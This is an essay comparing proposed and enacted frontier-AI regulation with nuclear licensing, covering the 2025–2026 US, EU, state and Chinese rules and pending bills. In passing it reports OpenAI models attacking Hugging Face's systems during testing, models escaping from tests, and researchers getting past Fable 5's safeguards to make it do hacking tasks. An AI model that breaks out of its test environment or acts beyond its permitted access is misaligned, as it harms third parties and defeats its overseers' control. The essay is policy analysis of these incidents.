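Winter and Bullock write that removing the regulatory barriers to nuclear power could have prevented hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. That is plausible worldwide, since 26 missing reactors over 40 years would account for about 200,000 deaths if coal replaced them all. But it assumes that regulation stopped the reactors, and according to the construction studies, regulation was only partly responsible. Lang (2017) estimates that nuclear power might now cost a tenth of what it does if the early cost trend had continued. That estimate extends a trend from the industry's first years across half a century in which engineers also discovered dangers they had overlooked.

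### Nuclear reform and AI's electricity

AI companies now have a direct interest in how strict nuclear regulation is, because they want reactors to power their data centres. In May 2025, President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC. His order named AI among the industries that nuclear energy could supply, and criticised the agency for trying to protect Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the cost.

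Guerra and Khlaaf object to the order in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. The order told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose, and the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf say that neither principle has a well-tested replacement. They fear that a less independent NRC will let the public be exposed to more radiation for the benefit of AI companies, some of which have invested in the nuclear firms that would supply them.

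They also oppose using language models to write licensing documents. Writing a safety case forces engineers to work out why a plant is safe, and a company loses that benefit if a model writes it. This objection would apply equally to an AI developer that had one of its models write the safety case for the next.

Looser nuclear rules would not solve the AI companies' immediate shortage of electricity. Guerra and Khlaaf note that the companies want at least five gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while a nuclear plant often takes 10 to 20 years to develop.

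Some reforms would speed up reviews without lowering the standard. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends giving key NRC offices enough staff, ending mandatory hearings and reassessing the duty to reduce radiation doses. The Regulatory Review's *Why U.S. Nuclear Licensing Moves So Slowly* (2026) reports a more radical idea of having the Department of Energy permit non-commercial reactors without an NRC licence. The more useful lesson for AI is to hire enough reviewers. Even at $1 million each, 500 specialists would cost an AI agency $500 million a year, about 5 percent of what Anthropic alone spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

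### Would the largest companies gain?

A licence costs a small company about as much as it costs a large one. Suppose an AI licence cost $200 million a year, less than many companies have spent preparing a single reactor application. That would be 0.5 percent of Anthropic's yearly spending on computing at its recent rate, 20 percent of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year, and four times the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million.

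Critics suspect this is the purpose. According to the Washington Examiner, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". *Regulatory capture* means an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years.

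The Civil Aeronautics Board is a good warning, but its example concerns economic regulation. The board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, many new ones entered the market, even though they still needed safety certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An AI regulator would threaten competition much less if the law let it judge only whether a model was safe, not whether the market needed another developer. Capture can also make a regulator too lenient, as when the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the review of the 737 MAX.

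Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) offers a weaker reply. It repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and adds that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. But a restaurant's permits cost far less than a reactor licence.

A law could instead exempt small developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in yearly spending would. Licensing would then burden the largest companies but not their smaller competitors, at least until those competitors could build dangerous models too. The market is already concentrated. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as dominant and proposes banning them from using price or quality of service to hold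 back start-ups that depend on their models.

Some of the sharpest critics of AI companies want strict regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article in The New Republic, calls it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026) argues similarly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*, also in The New Republic, compares AI companies with oil producers. Around 2021, a few European producers published fairly plausible plans to cut oil and gas production, apparently because they feared that governments might require it. Governments did not, and the industry has since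 abandoned most such plans. The article adds that even the greener companies lobbied throughout against laws they disliked. On this evidence, we can learn more from an AI company's support for a binding law than from its voluntary promises.

One current dispute is whether AI companies should get an antitrust exemption so that they can agree to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". An exemption is risky because companies that may agree on when to release models could also use the agreement to keep prices high. Winter and Bullock suggest a narrower protection for companies that share specified kinds of safety information. Under their proposal, OpenAI could warn Anthropic about a way that models escape from tests, but the two companies could not agree on a release schedule.

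### Would the government gain too much power?

People ask language models about history, medicine and politics, so an official who could refuse a developer a licence might also influence the answers its models give. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. That order covers only government purchases, but a licensing authority could put similar pressure on every developer.

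The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* warns that the government would reserve the best models for favoured companies. Sacks likewise thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

However, power over AI is already concentrated. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) argues that a few private companies are setting rules for how citizens read, deliberate and decide, without asking them. The government also influences AI companies without a licensing law. Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) describes "off the books" regulation, in which companies keep national security officials informed because they expect stricter rules if something alarms those officials. According to the Economic Security Project, in 2026 OpenAI delayed the full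 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic kept two of its main products offline for 18 days during a dispute over export controls.

A statute could give officials less discretion than they have now by listing the only grounds for refusing a model, such as its ability to help someone make biological weapons. It could also set firm deadlines and allow proper appeals, which the old encryption rules did not. But nobody can measure a model's risk precisely, so an official who disliked a company's politics could still delay its model on safety grounds, and a judge would struggle to tell whether the concern was sincere.

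### What delay would cost patients

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, makes the case for lighter regulation. AI is already speeding up drug discovery and improving diagnosis. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that these benefits make restraint much harder to sustain than it was for nuclear weapons. Most countries lost little by giving up such weapons, but restraint on AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis and faster economic growth. Koonin also expects mandatory safety tests before release to work badly, because the risks are so broad and the technology changes so fast.

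Koonin would still require AI companies to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety test results, and any incidents. A government body could read these records in confidence and require companies to fix problems, much as bank examiners do, but companies could release a model without waiting for approval. Koonin concedes that such requirements can turn into "compliance theater". Koonin also wants public money for interpretability research and for protecting infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks.

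An invented example shows how the cost of delay compares with the possible gain in safety. Suppose medical uses of frontier AI will eventually save 200,000 lives every year, and licensing makes all these benefits arrive three months late. The total loss is

0.25 × 200,000 = 50,000 lives.

Suppose licensing also reduces the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people by 1 in 1,000. That saves an expected

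0.001 × 10 million = 10,000 lives a year,

so licensing makes up for the delay after five years. If it reduces the chance by only 1 in 100,000, it saves 100 lives a year and needs 500 years. The existing trials don't show which figure is closer to the truth, so people who agree about the value of medical AI can still disagree about licensing.

The delay matters even though new drugs spend years in clinical trials, because a drug discovered three months later will usually reach patients three months later. A regulator could reduce this loss by letting hospitals and drug researchers use a model under supervision while it reviewed the public version, much as Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first. Specialised medical systems would not need a frontier licence unless they had dangerous abilities themselves.

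### Which mistake is easier to undo

A legislature can repeal strict rules that prove needless, and the US government dropped most of its encryption controls in 2000. But repeal can be slow. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, and part of the NRC's rulebook dates from 1956. An industry can also lose skills while it waits. Eash-Gates and colleagues list gaps in skills and training among the possible reasons for slow work at recent American reactor projects. Repeal also comes too late for patients who died waiting for a treatment that the rules delayed.

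A legislature can tighten light rules within weeks of a disaster, but it cannot undo a pandemic or recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. Rules written in a panic may also be bad. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to regulate harshly and incompetently, which could hurt the industry without protecting the public.

Regulators tend to fear approving something harmful more than delaying something useful. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration became rightly famous for refusing, in the early 1960s, to approve thalidomide, which caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. An official who delays a good drug rarely hears from the families of people it would have saved, so regulators have a reason to be too cautious. AI companies have the opposite bias, because they would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

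The usual argument for erring on the side of strictness is that AI could do irreversible harm. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Their reply works well against a ban lasting decades but less well against a three-month review, which would give up that protection for much less time. This difference favours short reviews of the most dangerous models, provided they stay short. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* argues instead that the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to run more small experiments and find harms while they can still be limited.

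Winter and Bullock's own answer is to prepare before deciding. Their essay *Radical Optionality* assumes that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what the most advanced systems will be able to do, and that a government needs years to learn how to regulate them. They would therefore avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost any amount of public money on the ability to impose good ones later. In practice, the government would

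- require developers to report test results and security measures to it in confidence, and to publish less sensitive information,
- have independent auditors check whether companies follow their own safety policies,
- protect employees who report dangers, even when no company has broken a law,
- let an agency update the legal definition of a frontier model, so that it does not go out of date while a legislature debates.

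Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, rather than developers. Winter and Bullock describe one abandoned federal reporting rule as requiring about five companies to send one email every few months. These measures would be useful whether or not licensing followed.

The plan's weakness is that a government could go on preparing forever. Winter and Bullock published it in April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that attack was the sign to stop preparing and regulate. Winter and Bullock suggest one tool that would help, a rule that takes effect only if a specified event happens. For example, a legislature could decide now that any developer whose model breaks into an outside company's systems must get approval before running similar tests again. Such a break-in is much easier to verify than a claim that a model can now help with biological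 weapons.

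## What the laws, bills and government practice of 2025 and 2026 have chosen

Winter and Bullock's advice to prepare first and impose heavy rules later is close to what most legislatures have done. By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws that require the largest AI developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. China does require permission, mainly to control what chatbots say. The US government has no statute for licensing AI models, but in June 2026 it gave Anthropic an order that led the company to withdraw its two newest models the same evening.

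### Three states that require disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

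A British nuclear operator also writes its own safety case, but a regulator then decides whether it is good enough, which nobody does for a developer's framework in California. The law does make a large developer's voluntary framework binding, because the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small compared with Anthropic's spending on computing, which was about $1 million every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

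Under SB 53, developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if somebody is injured or dies as a result. Nuclear operators must report much smaller problems within hours. SB 53 is stronger on internal use than on incident reporting. About every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from running its models inside the company.

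New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have set a safety standard, though a vague one, by forbidding a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law leaves this out. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

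*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks of this kind and contrasts it with 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated licences. The details are still undecided, and Ziosi (2026) argues in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world.

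The choice of a revenue threshold already looks doubtful. A company that raised billions from investors and kept its models to itself would have no revenue, so it would escape the main duties however capable its models were. The spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer would cover it.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator more power than any of the state laws does. Since August 2025 it has placed special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

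A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Most of the leading American developers signed it, though Meta refused. Signatories must file a first report within two days if an incident severely disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death. They must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept, send the Commission a report on why a new model stays within that limit, and normally let outside experts test the model. This comes close to a safety case, except that the company sets the limit and can release the model without waiting for the Commission's opinion.

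The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can run its own tests, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum. The power to withdraw a model resembles the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to suspend a licence, but developers don't need European officials' approval before release, so the officials have to find problems themselves afterwards.

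### China's approval of chatbots

Chinese rules from August 2023 require a company to get official clearance before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot. The company assesses its own service and files the results with the Cyberspace Administration, and officials check the service before they register it. They had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

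The national standard for these assessments sets numerical pass marks, which no Western AI law does. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

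Officials can set a pass mark because most of the test covers content that a person can judge by reading the answer, beginning with whether it violates "core socialist values". Nobody can tell by reading a model's answers whether it would help someone start a pandemic, and a 10 percent failure rate would be far too high for that risk. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they do little about models escaping during testing.

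The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cites China as a warning, saying that its government has turned registration into a licensing regime and can veto which AI products people may use and what those products may output. The Institute fears that the White House could gain similar leverage if it vetted models before release, because an AI company would earn nothing from a model until officials approved it.

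### How the US government withdrew two models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nevertheless called the arrangement voluntary only "in form" because it created a government-managed review before release.

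Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls instead. Under American law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even if that person works in California. The department can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic such a letter about two new models, Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5. The letter forbade access by any foreign national, including those Anthropic employed. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

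Lutnick wrote that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform hacking tasks, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

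The department lifted the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that in late June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department then withdrew the rest of the controls, citing an evaluation of the remaining "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

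In January 2025 the Biden administration had already issued a rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Unlike that rule, which was public and controlled the file that contains a model, the June letter was secret and also applied to people who only typed questions into a model running on Anthropic's computers. Representative Sam Liccardo called it "a significant new application of export control authorities" in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

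OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk consultancy, quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

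### Licensing without a licensing law

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Adam Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his full argument as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration now decides what standard a new model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it, as a licensing authority would. Congress never gave it this power. Companies can refuse to take part, but what happened to Anthropic gives them a reason not to.

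People with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the right, described the June order as a de facto, involuntary preapproval regime. Axios' *AI+ Government* wrote that Lutnick was "effectively creating a licensing regime".

The description fits GPT-5.6 better than it fits Fable 5. The Commerce Department did not require approval before Fable 5's release, but restricted the model afterward. OpenAI did wait for approval of GPT-5.6, though no law required it to. Two cases in one summer are little evidence of a system, but a company about to spend billions on its next model will reasonably assume that officials could intervene again.

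As a licensing system, it lacks most of what protects an applicant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which publishes its requirements and gives reasons that a court can review. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but had not published it when Conner wrote in October. He listed open questions about which models it covers, who may see it, and whether a company that joins may still share models with foreign governments. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June decision and did not have to. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual way of challenging an agency in court. In Daniel Bernstein's case, a federal judge struck down encryption rules that had much the same fault.

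Secrecy makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a "trusted partner" before an election. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to write that power into law, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

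The Atlantic Council proposes more specific limits. The government's model testers would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the Commerce Department could suspend a model on public sale. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The article also warns that when testing is voluntary, companies will tell the testers less if what they say can get a product shut down. Nuclear regulators avoid much of this problem by making reports compulsory.

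The testers are poorly placed to resist pressure. They work in a small division of the Commerce Department that the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center's new name also combines innovation with standards, a mixture much like the one that led Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

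The administration has also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

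Audits are a weaker check when companies hire their own auditors, because they can choose lenient ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This is slightly exaggerated, since British and American government testers also publish results, but the worry is fair. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that their income would not depend on pleasing the companies they examine.

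### The bills in Congress

Congress could replace these arrangements with a statute, but it has been slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on three Senate bills. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

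*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the **MONITOR** bill on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the closest of the three to nuclear licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer couldn't release the model if the regulator did nothing, so it would have a strong reason to produce good evidence. Independent organisations, rather than officials, would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

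**SAFE AI** is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, much as the NRC's resident inspectors work at each nuclear plant, and would test models before both internal use and release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and call the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

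**FRONTIER.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill requires the least of developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original, bipartisan version on 23 July with four cosponsors, seven weeks after the 269-page draft it came from, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

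The difference between MONITOR and SAFE AI matters most for unreleased models. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a rule requiring approval only before release would have applied too late. SAFE AI's evaluators would already have been on site, and one of them might have acted on the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed. However, testing before internal use would not have prevented the attack by itself, because the attack began during a test.

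SAFE AI also goes further than nuclear law in that it would let the regulator require a company to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The closest nuclear equivalent is that an operator needs the NRC's approval to raise a reactor's power output, but the NRC does not limit how fast the industry's designs improve.

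The draft's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic's spending on computing kept growing fourfold a year, it would be

4^1.5 = 8

times as large by then.

The July version of FRONTIER borrowed from biosafety levels by dividing developers into three tiers, each of which had to meet all the requirements of the tiers below it. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. At the maximum, a violation lasting thirty days would cost $30 million, about 1 percent of what Anthropic spends on computing in that time. Independent organisations would verify developers' safety work, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether these verifiers were independent of the industry. Office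 of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text, defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds as California's law, harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

The AI Kill Switch Act, also from 23 July, is simpler. Sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran (*The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026*, 2026), it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). This power is useful only if the government learns of the danger in time. Because the bill exempts structured testing from its reporting duty, the government might not hear of another incident like the one at Hugging Face. An order also could not shut down an open-weight model that people are running on their own computers. Senator John Kennedy planned a separate kill switch bill in September.

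Other bills would make testing compulsory. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy before selling them (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The department runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so it has relevant experts and secure buildings. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would also set up testing before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

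Federal law could strengthen regulation, but it could also weaken it by overriding state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft that led to FRONTIER would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. A Senate draft in September combined a similar override with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days after that report, ARI and its allies urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The three December bills leave stronger state laws in place, which is a large change in a few months.

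Two AI companies have written their own proposals. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model at the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control (The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026)). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thinks it could even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

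OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would require an evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this requirement would depend on federal testers having enough staff to keep up with every release. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. OpenAI also relies on liability for severe harm to make companies take the other duties seriously, but its blueprint offers only one principle on liability and no workable standard.

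### The approaches compared

The table lists the approaches roughly in order, from those most like software law to those most like nuclear law. "Ordinary law" means that an approach leaves existing liability rules unchanged.

| Approach | Who is covered | Permission needed | Who tests | What to report, and how fast | Who can stop a model | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large developers, mostly above $500 million in revenue | No | The company, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Critical incidents: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | No regulator | Ordinary law |
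| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Developers of risky models | No | The company | Incidents outside structured testing | Federal government | Ordinary law |
| FRONTIER (bill) | Frontier developers, in tiers | No | Independent verifiers | Incidents: 72 hours in the July version | Commerce Secretary | Ordinary law |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission names | No, but the developer must notify | The company and outside experts, or the Commission | Serious incidents: 2 to 15 days under the code | European Commission | Makers of defective products |
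| US practice since June 2026 | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Not in law, but OpenAI waited for it | Federal agencies | Terms unpublished | Commerce Department, by export controls | Ordinary law |
| SAFE AI (draft) | Frontier developers | No, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Incidents, to the government | Commerce Secretary | Developers, for their models' unintended actions |
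| MONITOR (bill) | Developers of advanced models | Yes, before release | Independent verifiers | Test results, before release | The new regulator | Ordinary law |
| China's rules | Public chatbots and similar services | Yes, before public launch | The company, then officials | Major cyber incidents: within hours | Cyberspace Administration | Ordinary law |

China comes last because it already requires permission, though its tests have little to do with catastrophe. If the order ran instead from least to most protection against a pandemic, China's rules would be much nearer the top.

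### An inspection body run by the companies

Companies could also act before Congress does. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article on Live Science, Akhil Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI firms are "hostages of one another". If one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and a disaster at one would hurt them all. He considers government regulation essential, but wants the companies to regulate themselves in the meantime, as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island.

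Those operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. Only some of the conditions that helped it succeed hold for AI. AI companies share a reputation, and the incidents of summer 2026 damaged it. But a household in Pennsylvania could not leave a utility with a bad safety record for a distant one, whereas a bank that loses faith in OpenAI can move to Anthropic the same week. An AI company may therefore gain from a rival's scandal, unless it is bad enough to bring down the whole industry.

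Trade secrets are a greater obstacle. An INPO inspector is supposed to bring good ideas back to their own company, which does the inspected company little harm because the two companies rarely compete. A Google engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model might bring back something worth billions of dollars. Anthropic already redacts much of what METR, an outside evaluator that sells no models, finds most informative. An AI inspection body would probably need permanent staff who could not join a competitor for some years after leaving.

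INPO also had the NRC's backing, which proved decisive at Peach Bottom. The chemical industry shows what can happen without such backing. It launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in the United States in 1988, after the Bhopal disaster in India. In 2000 the researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that the programme's members had cut their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections and did not expel members who broke its rules.

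AI companies have taken small steps in Bhardwaj's direction. Several founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and information about threats, but it does not inspect its members. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's public models and published what they found. This showed that rivals can let each other test their models without revealing how they built them. Inspecting a competitor's test environment and monitoring, where the failures at OpenAI occurred, would be harder.

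### What the new rules borrow and what they leave out

Legislators have mostly borrowed the paperwork requirements of nuclear and laboratory regulation. Several places now require written safety plans and incident reports by law, and requirements for outside audits are coming. Each requirement is weaker than the one it was based on. For example, the NRC publishes nuclear operators' own accounts of what went wrong, while California will publish only anonymous summaries of its incident reports, starting in 2027.

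Governments have gained the power to stop a model faster than they have set standards for when to use that power. Europe can withdraw a model by law, and the United States did so in practice in June. But no government has defined how much catastrophic risk from AI is too much, as the NRC did for nuclear plants in its 1986 safety goals. Those goals came more than thirty years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. American regulators licensed reactors in the meantime, but under published technical requirements, which American AI companies do not have.

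Laboratory rules have had surprisingly little influence, given that AI companies named their own safety levels after them. No law in force sets out how developers should seal a test environment, the way the federal biosafety manual sets out how laboratories should contain an organism. None requires background checks on people who can access the most dangerous models, or requires developers to register copies of closed models or get approval to transfer them. The Select Agent Program imposes equivalents of all these requirements on 230 organisations, far more than the number of companies that develop frontier AI.

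Lawmakers have done almost nothing about how accidents would be paid for. No law requires AI developers to carry insurance or to contribute to a shared fund like the one that American reactor operators would pay into after a serious accident. SAFE AI would make developers liable for what their models do on their own, which would help a company in Hugging Face's position, but it would not make developers any more able to pay for the damage from a pandemic.
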